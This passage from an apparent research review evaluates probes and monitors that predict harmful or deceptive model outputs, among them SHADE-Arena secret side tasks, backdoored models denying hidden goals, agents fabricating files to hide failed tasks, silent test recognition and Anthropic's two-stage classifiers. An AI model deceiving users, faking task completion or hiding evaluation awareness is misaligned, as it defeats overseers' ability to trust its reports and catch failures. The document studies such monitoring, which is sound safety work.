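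The eighth model shows how closely the label depends on belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer paying business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of the model's denials to free users that it had the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" it has the goal, in which case its denials to them aren't lies. They could equally be lies that the probe missed, and the scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

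Their strongest results come from agents, models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. In SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, some agents also have secret instructions to do something the user didn't ask for. The best probe detected the steps that served the secret task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that could not see the agent's reasoning. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps by the agent Qwen3.5-397B than a text monitor built on the model Kimi K3 did.

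These figures measure detection of a secret task already under way. A step counts as positive only once the agent begins the task, and every earlier step counts as harmless, even though the agent has had its secret instructions from the start. If a probe detected the agent's intention earlier and raised an alarm, that alarm would count as a false positive.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how much a probe's detection rate can depend on the threshold. A linear probe for falsified results reached an AUROC of 0.979, yet it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-positive rate, and 18.9% at 1%. Gemini wrote these runs, but the probe used hidden states from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts. The probe therefore had no access to anything Gemini did not write down. Its success shows that the text of a run can contain strong evidence of deception, and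 that a probe on one model can detect this evidence in another model's work.

### Agents that hide a failed task

The most direct attempt to predict a lie before it happens is *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that fail at a task and may cover it up. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B jobs that it could not complete as asked. In some, a tool was broken, a file lacked the necessary information, or a decoy file was in place of the real one. In others, the agent discovered only after several stages that it had no download tool or that the target file did not exist. The instructions did not tell it to deceive anyone. It could report the problem, or it could guess, use another source without saying so, or invent a file and present the job as done.

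Li and colleagues collected 1,500 runs for training and 500 for testing, half honest and half deceptive in each set. In every run they marked the decisive step, the first at which the agent's behaviour reveals whether the run will turn out honest or deceptive. This might be fabricating a file in a deceptive run or admitting the failure in an honest one. The detector receives only the steps before the decisive one.

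For each layer, Li and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens the agent wrote in a step, and then over the steps. Each run thus became one set of averages. They trained a similarity function, or kernel, to separate honest runs from deceptive ones as clearly as possible, with a penalty to discourage it from relying on the type of task. A new run gets a score based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two groups of samples are. Because the new run is a single sample, the score reduces to

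score = 2 × (average similarity to deceptive runs − average similarity to honest runs) + constant

The constant is the same for every run, so the detector in effect determines which group of training runs the new one resembles more.

| Steps the detector could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All steps before the decisive one | 89.4% |
| The same, without the last seven | 90.4% |
| Only the first step | 51.2% |
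| The first ten steps | 80.0% |

The lower two figures are averages over eight detectors, which Li and colleagues trained on runs with the last zero to seven steps removed.

### How 51% and 90% fit together

Two results in the table seem at first to conflict. Removing the seven most recent steps does not make predictions worse, which suggests that the signal is present early, but predictions from the first step are no better than chance.

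The upper two rows count steps back from the decisive step, and the lower two count forward from the start. Removing seven steps leaves ten in a run that had 17 before the decisive one, but none in a run that had seven or fewer, so those shorter runs drop out. The 90.4% therefore describes only the longer runs, which come mainly from the two types of task with several stages, where the agent searches and retries before it gives up or makes something up.

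Those longer runs also seem easier to classify. All eight detectors, including the one trained on complete runs, scored higher on the runs with seven steps removed (88.7% to 91.4%) than on the complete set (78.2% to 89.4%). So the slight rise from 89.4% to 90.4% is not evidence that earlier steps carry more information. Li and colleagues don't say how many test runs remained at each distance, so it is hard to judge how precise the 90.4% is.

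The near-chance result at the first step (51.2%) makes sense because the agent usually hasn't met the obstacle yet and so has nothing to cover up. By the tenth step it may have tried a broken tool several times, and the hidden states may reflect how those attempts went as much as any inclination to lie. The first-step figure could also be too low, because Li and colleagues used detectors trained on longer stretches and did not train a new one for that step.

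The forward count is more realistic for a live monitor, because an operator can read only what the agent has done so far. Removing the last seven steps before a lie requires knowing when the lie will come. Reading the first ten steps gave 80.0%, but this figure covers only runs that had at least ten steps before the decisive one. Neither count shows how much warning the detector would give when an agent meets a broken tool and makes up a result two steps later.

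The setting also favoured the detector. Li and colleagues tested one fairly small model, and half the runs were deceptive, a far higher share than an operator would expect in practice. Every task contained an obstacle, so the results don't show how often the detector would flag an agent whose tools were working. The results also don't include a text classifier trained on the same runs, which might have predicted the outcome from the visible record of failed attempts. Since the labels describe what the agent did, Li and colleagues caution against treating the signal as evidence of an intention to deceive.

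### Steering the flagged runs

Li and colleagues also tried to change the outcome. For each task type and layer, they subtracted the average hidden state of the deceptive training runs from that of the honest ones, then averaged these differences over the task types to get one vector per layer. When the detector flagged a run, they added twice each layer's vector to that layer's hidden state at the latest token as the agent continued.

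| Outcome without steering | Flagged | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 of 250 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 of 250 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

At the threshold used, the detector flagged 86% of the deceptive runs and 19% of the honest ones. Steering turned 56% of the flagged deceptive runs honest but made 13 of the flagged honest runs deceptive. The share of honest outcomes in the whole test set rose from 50% to 71.6%.

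This is good evidence that changing the hidden states along this direction can change what the agent does, but weaker evidence that the detector had found a latent plan to deceive. The vector might make the agent readier to stop and report a problem, whatever it was going to do before. That is always the right response in these tasks, but an agent working on a job it could finish might give up too soon. A comparison with random vectors of the same size would help show how much the effect depends on this particular direction, since a random change in the *ForeSight* experiment had about half the effect of the chosen one. Li and colleagues also picked the steering strength that gave the most honest outcomes on the test set, so the 56% is probably somewhat high.

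### Recognising a test without saying so

A model may also behave well because it recognises that researchers are testing it, and never mention this. That would mislead the researchers about how it behaves elsewhere, even if every sentence it wrote were true. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought up testing without being asked 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

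To get labels for silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to keep any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They tried to predict the sign from hidden states at 11 points between the prompt and the answer, all before the sign appeared. They used ten linear probes, activation oracles, and 22 readouts from the Jacobian Lens, a method that translates a hidden state into the words it makes more likely. None of these predicted the sign reliably.

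That result is poor given how obvious the cues were. Under one system prompt, the model produced the sign on 99.7% of the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU and on 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. However, Donnelly and colleagues built all the readers on the original model, without information about the sign. A probe trained on the sign might do better, but no such label exists for an ordinary model.

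### Does a lie show up as low confidence?

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) averaged the probabilities a model gave to the tokens in each response, which an operator can monitor without a probe, and found no consistent sign of deception across models. For Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, asking the model to rate how likely its answer was to be true worked better. Low ratings identified deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88, in tests where nobody had told the model to lie. Token probabilities worked better than the ratings for a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, on one benchmark, but that result rests on only 33 deceptive responses.

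The ratings fail when training has changed what the model treats as true. Asad and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-72B that gives false answers whenever the user's message contains a female name. The model rated those false answers 0.87 out of 1 on average, and neither the ratings nor the token probabilities could distinguish them from its correct answers. These answers may not be lies under the definition Hollinsworth and colleagues use, but they would misinform a user just as much.

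A rating also comes too late to be a forecast, because the model gives it along with the answer. Asad and colleagues looked for an earlier signal in Qwen's hidden states. Their probes detected the model's recognition that a response was deceptive with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, but the researchers found no evidence that this signal was active while the model was writing it.

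## What if the decision forms only during the writing, and how much warning is left?

A probe can't detect the effects of events that haven't happened yet. After the model has read the prompt, the software may randomly pick an unlikely word, a tool may return an error, or the user may send another message. Any of these can change the answer, which limits how well even a perfect probe could predict what the model will write.

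### The ceiling set by random sampling

Suppose an operator tests a probe on 200 prompts. Half lead to a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the other half 60% of the time. The probe separates the two groups without error, but it can't predict which words the model will sample.

| Prompts | Harmful answers | Harmless answers | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 low-risk | 10 | 90 | Harmless |
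| 100 high-risk | 60 | 40 | Harmful |

The best predictions are right for 90 + 60 of the 200 answers, an accuracy of 75%. Predicting "harmless" every time would already reach 65%. For the AUROC, compare each of the 70 harmful answers with each of the 130 harmless ones, which makes 9,100 pairs. The harmful answer has the higher score in 60 × 90 = 5,400 pairs, and the scores tie in 3,300, which count half:

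AUROC = (5,400 + 1,650) / 9,100 ≈ 0.77

More training data or a better choice of layer couldn't raise either figure, because the missing information doesn't exist yet when the probe reads the prompt.

Several studies avoid this ceiling by using greedy decoding, which gives each prompt a single fixed answer. If the greedy answer were harmful for every high-risk prompt and harmless for every low-risk one, the same probe would score 100%, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROCs above 0.99 in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* are for greedy answers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, also switched off sampling when they built a large test set for monitors. The same probes would probably score lower on a chat service that draws tokens at random.

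How much lower depends on how often a model responds differently to the same request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 answers to each request, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely token, and at 1, the highest setting, it samples from its own probabilities. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got different labels on different runs.

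For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the usual verdict across many samples 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. So even a probe that correctly predicted the usual verdict for every request would be wrong about roughly one answer in ten at temperature 1. Random sampling doesn't explain all of the mismatch, because some requests changed label even under greedy decoding. Larsen attributes those changes to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging.

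The errors that remain under a 90% ceiling fall disproportionately on the requests that produce the harmful answers a monitor exists to catch. The models refused most of the requests every time, and those are easy to predict. Within each model, requests that more often led to compliance tended to be less stable, so harmful answers come disproportionately from requests where the outcome depends on chance. Stability also varies by subject. Among requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

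The ceiling applies to predicting single answers. An operator could instead collect several answers per prompt, train a probe to estimate the share that are harmful, and block any prompt where that share is too high. But in the example above, blocking only the high-risk prompts would let through 10 harmful answers, and blocking both groups would stop all 130 harmless ones. Even a low share isn't safe if users can try again, because a prompt that produces harmful answers 10% of the time has a 65% chance of producing at least one in ten tries.

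### Answers that settle during the reasoning

A probe that reads later has more information, because the model processes the words it has already generated when it produces the next ones. But when a model reasons before it answers, it can be hard to know how late the probe needs to read.

In the group-chat experiment by Mendi and Bent, probes could easily read the decision to speak or stay silent after the reasoning, but not before it. Probes placed a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68, which the word counts alone could explain. A monitor reading the hidden states at any of these earlier points would have given almost no indication of the decision.

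Other answers settle much sooner. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on problems in maths, logic and science. They cut off each model's reasoning after each sentence, made it answer at once, and recorded its confidence. Confidence mostly rose in one jump. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest one-sentence rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

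The position of the jump depended mainly on the model. Google's Gemma 4 26B often settled on its final answer after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b took 43 to 68%. To test whether the text after the jump had much effect on the answer, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard maths problems. When they altered numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered numbers before it.

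Before the jump, gpt-oss-20b sometimes committed to a different answer with high confidence and then dropped it. A probe at that point could read the current guess correctly and still predict the wrong final answer. Scalena and colleagues trained a second probe to detect whether the model had settled. On one set of maths problems, it signalled too early in only 6% of gpt-oss-20b's runs. It was less reliable on Gemma, signalling too early in 16% of runs and missing the change in 25% of the runs where it should have signalled.

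These results can't be applied directly to safety. Scalena and colleagues kept only problems where the reasoning clearly helped the model, which excludes answers already fixed by the end of the prompt. Also, a model has to work out the answer to a maths problem, but it may recognise a harmful request immediately.

A model that recognises a harmful request may still comply with it. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusals and tracked its score as several models reasoned. In poorly aligned models, the score stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. An operator who relied on the earlier readings would have expected a refusal.

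The scores may have been high partly because the probe had learned to recognise harmful subjects. Yin and colleagues took their examples of refusals from harmful requests and their other examples from ordinary chat. The drop in the score was not just an artefact of the probe, though, because the models complied with far fewer harmful requests when Yin and colleagues disabled a small number of attention heads that pushed the score down.

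### Tool results and later messages

An agent's behaviour can depend on text that isn't in the prompt. If a user asks an agent to summarise the day's emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward a password, the prompt's hidden states can't contain anything about that email. The same limit helps explain why predictions about the agents that hid failed tasks were no better than chance at the first step and improved over later steps. An operator can read the hidden states again after every tool result, but the warning time is then only the time between the agent reading the result and acting on it.

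Later messages from the user can also change what the model writes. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) asked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the same questions in different orders. They found that its answer to a question about vaccines or self-harm could change from acceptable to harmful depending on the earlier questions. A reading taken at the first message could not have accounted for the messages that followed.

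Johnson and Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, also derived a formula for when such a change will happen. They published it in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026. The formula represents each item in the conversation so far as a vector P. It uses two further vectors, B for good content and D for bad content, each averaged from the hidden states of six example phrases. The number of good outputs before the first bad one is then

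n* = Σ (P·B − P·D) e^(P·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number. The sum runs over the items in the conversation, T is a scaling constant, and a product such as P·B is larger when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions.

The formula comes from a simplified model with a single attention head. The head takes a weighted average of everything so far, and the next output is good or bad depending on which of B and D matches that average better. The numerator measures how strongly the conversation so far favours good output. The denominator measures how far each additional good output shifts the balance towards bad, which can happen when D is long and points in nearly the same direction as B. If the balance starts at 0.6 in favour of good output and each good output lowers it by 0.25, it is 0.1 after two outputs and −0.15 after three, so the fourth output is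 bad. The formula gives 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4, which rounds up to three good outputs. If the denominator is negative, good outputs reinforce each other and the model can keep producing them.

The evidence for the formula is thin. In their preprint, Johnson and Huo tested it on 18 combinations of model and prompt, using six models with 124 to 410 million parameters. It predicted 16 of the 18 correctly, compared with 13 for a rule that always predicts an immediate bad output. Their significance tests compare the formula with coin tosses, but a method with the simple rule's 72% success rate would score 16 or better by luck about 9% of the time. In most of these cases, the bad output also came without delay, which left little time for a warning. The method can also fail on negation, because the vector for "The Earth is not flat" is close to the one for "flat".

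In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, outside critic Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield compares the approach to "explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". He objects that the simplified model can't represent safety training, that Johnson and Huo tested only old, basic models, and that their results don't significantly support their conclusions. Johnson replied that these models share the basic design of frontier systems and that some had billions of parameters, although the preprint lists none that large. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) extends the comparison to models of up to 12 billion parameters and reports good agreement. That partly answers the objection about size, but the formula still needs to be tested on current assistants with safety training.

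### Predicting the answer from unfinished reasoning

Chan and colleagues predicted models' answers from their unfinished reasoning. They used open models that other developers had fine-tuned to reason about maths and science, with no further safety training. These models often complied with harmful requests, and their reasoning was a poor guide to what they would do. In one example, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not help, then gave the instructions.

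Chan and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning on each request. They then removed the last sentence and had the model answer again, repeating this until they had an answer for every length of reasoning. An automatic evaluator labelled each answer safe or unsafe, so each label describes how the model would answer if it stopped reasoning at that sentence. Copying the final answer's label onto every earlier sentence would have hidden any changes between safe and unsafe answers. The 313 requests in the StrongReject benchmark produced 10,263 labelled examples for s1.1-7B, the main model, with reasoning of up to 500 tokens.

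The probe read the last layer's hidden state, compressed to 50 numbers. Chan and colleagues compared it with several monitors that read only the text. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, on the same task, and gave GPT-4.1-nano instructions but no examples. They also applied the benchmark's own harmfulness classifier, either to the whole reasoning text or to each paragraph separately, in which case the most harmful paragraph determined the result.

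The table shows results on StrongReject for s1.1-7B and two models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. Safe answers are the positive class throughout, so random guessing scores the proportion of answers that are safe.

| Monitor | s1.1-7B, F1 | s1.1-7B, PR-AUC | R1-Qwen-7B, F1 | R1-Qwen-7B, PR-AUC | R1-Llama-8B, F1 | R1-Llama-8B, PR-AUC |
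|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 27.0 | 27.0 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| ModernBERT | 43.6 | 47.9 | 26.3 | 41.4 | 43.6 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | – | 43.8 | – | 37.7 | – |
| Harmfulness classifier, whole text | 51.8 | 58.7 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 52.2 | 50.7 |
| Harmfulness classifier, worst paragraph | 51.3 | 58.5 | 42.8 | 53.2 | 52.4 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 73.3 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 58.0 | 54.2 |

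On s1.1-7B the probe was clearly the best by both measures. It also won on two other benchmarks, though on one of them, HarmBench, ModernBERT came closer, with an F1 of 65.0 against 73.7. (ModernBERT's results for R1-Llama-8B are identical to those for s1.1-7B, including the margins of error, so one set may be a copying mistake.)

On the R1-distilled models, the probe still had the highest F1, but by PR-AUC the paragraph classifier matched it on R1-Qwen-7B and beat it on R1-Llama-8B. The two measures can rank the methods differently because only F1 depends on a threshold. Chan and colleagues trained the probe on this task, while the classifier's usual threshold is meant for judging whether finished answers are harmful. For these two models, an operator might do as well without the hidden states by choosing a better threshold for the classifier.

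Seven computer science students read the requests and reasoning for 60 test cases and found it very hard to predict whether each answer would be safe. The students who first received 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 52, and the others averaged 57. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, did better than both groups and GPT-4.1 with the examples in its prompt. Some students relied on the length of the reasoning or on words such as "illegal", but reported that neither reliably matched the outcome.

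To measure how far ahead probes could predict, Chan and colleagues let s1.1-7B reason for up to 4,000 tokens, or about 240 sentences. The probes predicted the answer the model would give 50 sentences later. Their F1 was between 35 and 40 after reading five sentences or fewer, and about 50 to 60 after reading 30 to 40. Fifty sentences is roughly 800 tokens, or about 17 seconds at 50 tokens a second, which would be enough time to stop the model or switch to a safer one.

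Probes trained only on finished reasoning predicted the outcome ahead of time even better than probes trained specifically to do so. Chan and colleagues suggest that the outcome may often be fixed early and that the later reasoning mostly elaborates on it. If so, a probe that reads the model's current leaning will usually be right about its later answer too, without detecting any plan for the next 50 sentences.

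Predictions improved as the model reasoned, with F1 rising steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Guessing scored 27 in the shorter runs, so a reading at the end of the prompt gave roughly half of the eventual improvement over guessing. In the R1-distilled models, F1 levelled off, so the best time to read differs between models.

Chan and colleagues tested only harmful requests, and only models whose safety training had been weakened by later fine-tuning. The results don't show how often the probe would raise an alarm on ordinary traffic, or whether it would work on a model that rarely fails to refuse.

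Long outputs leave more room for an answer to change, and Ashok and May found that their prompt-only probes were less accurate when the model wrote more. But the correlation between output length and accuracy was only −0.06, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation, and the correlation for prompt length was close to zero. Length alone is therefore little help in deciding which forecasts to distrust. Their stronger point is that some prompts can't contain enough information to predict the model's answer if its explanation has any influence on that answer.

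### How early do the alarms come?

The experiments so far show how accurate a reading is at a chosen moment. A live monitor scores every token, so it should be judged by whether its first alarm comes before the failure.

PREWARN (pre-onset warning evaluation), which De Negri and colleagues introduced in November 2026, directly measures how much warning a monitor gives before a failure begins. It requires a set of responses with the onset of each failure marked. Evaluators fix the alarm threshold in advance, run the monitor on new responses, and record where the first alarm falls in each. Among failing responses that trigger an alarm, the early-warning rate is the share in which the first alarm comes before the onset. Evaluators also report the median lead in tokens.

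Some alarms will come before the onset by luck, especially if failures tend to start late. PREWARN therefore compares the monitor with random alarms, which flag each token with the same small probability. De Negri and colleagues set that probability so that random alarms disturb as many healthy responses as the monitor does. A monitor gives real warning only to the extent that it does better than the random alarms.

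The case study of endless repetition used ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, sampled at temperature 0.7 from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked every response in the test sets that had hit the length limit. The probes were trained to give high scores from 256 tokens before the start of a loop onwards. Some were ordinary linear probes. Others, called adapted probes, came with small trainable additions to the layers beneath them, which require a second run through those layers.

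The table shows results at a target false-positive rate of 5%. The length rule raises an alarm only when a response reaches the limit.

| Model | Monitor | AUROC | First alarm before onset | Same for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Length rule | 0.999 | 0% | 25% | 3,276 tokens after onset |
| Apertus | Linear probe | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
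| Apertus | Adapted probe | 0.998 | 72% | 25% | 232 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 | Linear probe | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | Linear probe | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |
| Mistral | Adapted probe | 0.995 | 39% | 17% | 44 tokens after |

On Apertus and Llama, the probes warned of most loops before they started, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens, or about three to five seconds at 50 tokens a second. The percentages understate the probes' advantage over random alarms, because random alarms caught only about a third of the loops at all, while the probes caught nearly all of them. On Mistral, the probes rarely gave a warning, because most first alarms came after the loop had started. They still detect loops there, and could be used to stop the model before it generates thousands of useless tokens.

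Anyone choosing a monitor by AUROC would have missed these differences. Across the layers of Apertus, the AUROC of one type of probe never fell below 0.96, but the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that it flagged was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. When De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 differently trained probes by AUROC, the ranking agreed only weakly with how much warning each probe gave.

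A probe can score well because it reacts to harmful text that the model has already written. Medicine has had the same problem. De Negri and colleagues cite a study of a system that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in hospital patients. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for those made before doctors had begun to respond. The system may have been reacting partly to the doctors' suspicions.

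The warnings were also less robust than the detections. On prompts from two sources that De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training, the linear probes for Llama and Mistral still caught almost every loop, but the share of first alarms that came before the loop started fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. The original warnings may also have depended partly on response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after the point where healthy responses end, so a probe could gain some accuracy just by detecting that a response has run long.

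We can't assume that the warning times for endless repetition apply to deception or harm. A response may drift towards repetition over hundreds of tokens, but a model might move from harmless background to dangerous instructions within a sentence. De Negri and colleagues' review of earlier work found no comparable test for harmful content. One evaluation counts an alarm as timely if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence, whether or not it came before the harm. Another gives no credit for alarms before that sentence, even if they correctly predict the harm.

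### How long do harmful answers stay harmless?

Even without such a test, we can estimate how much warning is possible from where the harm begins in an answer. Li and colleagues used a language model to find the first harmful word in harmful answers. That word fell within the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of them, and most answers turned harmful much later. A monitor could therefore wait for ten tokens, or a fifth of a second at 50 tokens a second, and still read the hidden states before the harm begins in almost every case.

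Waiting until the model has written a few tokens would help with the sampling ceiling. In the 200-prompt example, a high-risk prompt leads to harm 60% of the time, and no reading of the prompt can predict which answers will be harmful. After ten tokens the model may have started to apologise or to comply, and its hidden states reflect which. *ForeSight* is consistent with this, since its classifier was more accurate after the answer's first token than at the end of the prompt.

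Ten tokens won't be enough to decide every case. The fine-tuned model in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* often produced harmful text after a prompt that made a refusal look likely, and Kazei's small model sometimes began to refuse and then answered anyway. Li and colleagues' count also comes only from answers generated with greedy decoding, and they used one model to judge where harm begins. When a model reasons before answering, harmful material may appear in the reasoning well before the answer begins.

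A monitor can keep reading after the tenth token with little delay. Li and colleagues' monitor, Kelp, scores every token from the model's hidden states and adds about 0.4 milliseconds per token. Such a monitor would need training examples from throughout the answer, because the probes that Dong and colleagues fitted at the end of the prompt became less accurate in the middle of answers before recovering.

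Kelp's training works against early warning, however. Li and colleagues had labels only for whole answers, so they trained Kelp to score the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and the last ten according to the label. This reduces false alarms at the start of safe answers, but it also teaches the monitor to ignore any sign in those first tokens that a harmful answer is coming. PREWARN's probes learned to respond to early signs of failure, because their training labels turned positive 256 tokens before it. To train a monitor for harmful answers in the same way, developers would need to mark where the harm begins in each training example.

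## How many false alarms would it raise, and what should an alarm trigger?

A monitor can warn well in advance and still be unusable if nearly all its alarms are false. The share of alarms that are false depends as much on the base rate of harmful exchanges as on the probe, and such exchanges are rare in ordinary traffic.

### A hundred harmful exchanges in a million

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and that a probe catches 90% of them with a 1% false-positive rate. A slower second check examines only the flagged exchanges, and keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

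| | Harmful | Harmless | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

With the probe alone, a reviewer would read about 112 exchanges to find a harmful one, compared with about two when the second check is added. A single monitor would need a false-positive rate of 0.01% to do as well.

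The second check can't recover the 10 harmful exchanges that the probe missed, so operators have a reason to set the probe's threshold low. If a lower threshold let the probe catch 98 of the 100 at a 5% false-positive rate, about 93 true alarms and 500 false ones would remain after the second check. The operator would catch seven or eight more harmful exchanges, but would also run five times as many second checks and annoy 400 more users.

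All of this assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if the same requests cause errors in both. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as how a famous data breach happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to do the same job, flagged 0.3% of the coding requests and 14.1% of the security questions.

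Suppose 1% of a million harmless requests are security questions. The probe then flags 0.76% of all the requests and the language model flags 0.44%. About 115 requests would trigger both detectors if their errors were independent among security questions and among other requests. Multiplying the overall rates gives only about 33, because it ignores that security questions are overrepresented among the probe's false alarms and that the language model is also likely to flag them. The true number would be higher than 115 if the detectors tended to flag the same requests within each group.

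A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu added attack text to harmful requests and gave them to Llama 3.2 1B. A detector compared the model's hidden states over the first eight tokens of each answer with those from earlier refusals and harmful answers. On 226 refusals and 14 harmful answers, it had an AUROC of 0.96 but an average precision of only 0.59. A constant guess would have an average precision of about 0.06.

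The accuracy and F1 that Xu reports correspond to 13 harmful answers caught and 27 false alarms. Two alarms in three were wrong, even though harmful answers made up 6% of the test. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful, the same error rates would mean that only about one alarm in 1,300 was right. The detector also did little forecasting. The labels came from short openings of the answers, so it was mostly judging text the model had already written.

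### Anthropic's two-stage system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads hidden states from every layer at each token. When its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads both sides of the conversation. The final score combines the two:

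final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

They tested the system for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what the system would have refused without refusing it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In a million exchanges, that means 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. If only 100 of the million were harmful, as in the example above, at least 400 of those refusals would be mistakes.

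Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the company's first classifiers, an 87% drop. The paper's own comparison shows a smaller improvement, because a system of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. In the same comparison, a two-stage version without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the final system.

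The clearer gain is in compute, since the final system needs about an eighth as much as the two-stage version without a probe and about a fortieth as much as a single classifier reading everything. Anthropic puts the extra compute at roughly 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first classifiers. The probe adds little because Claude computes the hidden states anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

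The savings did not make the system noticeably easier to break. Paid testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the older version, which had no probe. These counts are too small to show that the new system is harder to break, since at the older version's rate, testers would be expected to find about two in that many attempts.

### Why Anthropic's probe doesn't forecast

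Although this probe runs while Claude is writing, its training discourages it from predicting what comes next. The training labels cover whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges share the same harmless opening, and only one turns harmful later. An ordinary penalty would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening, which would in effect be a forecast. Cunningham and colleagues wanted the probe to call the opening harmless, so they weighted the penalty at each token t by

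weight(t) = e^z(t) / Σ e^z(s), summed over the tokens s in the exchange

Here z(t) is the probe's raw score, averaged over the last 16 tokens. If z is −4 in the opening and +3 where the harm appears, a token in the opening gets about a thousandth of the weight of a harmful one, so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the penalty. In an exchange that stays harmless, a confident alarm gets most of the weight and a large penalty. This reduces false alarms, but like Kelp's training, it also trains the probe to keep its score low until the harm appears.

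Booth writes in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic's probes flag trouble before an answer reaches the user. The probes could still be judging text the model has already written, because a system can check that text before the user sees it.

The 16-token average is meant to stop one odd token from raising an alarm. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) report that existing probes of this kind still rely too heavily on a few high-scoring tokens, and raise false alarms when a sensitive chemical or biological term appears in a harmless context. The proposed remedy is to train the probe so that several tokens must support an alarm.

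Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with those of the Haiku-based classifier than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with the classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, which suggests that one check can catch attacks the other misses but doesn't show that the two raise false alarms on different harmless requests. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

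### A short request inside a million tokens

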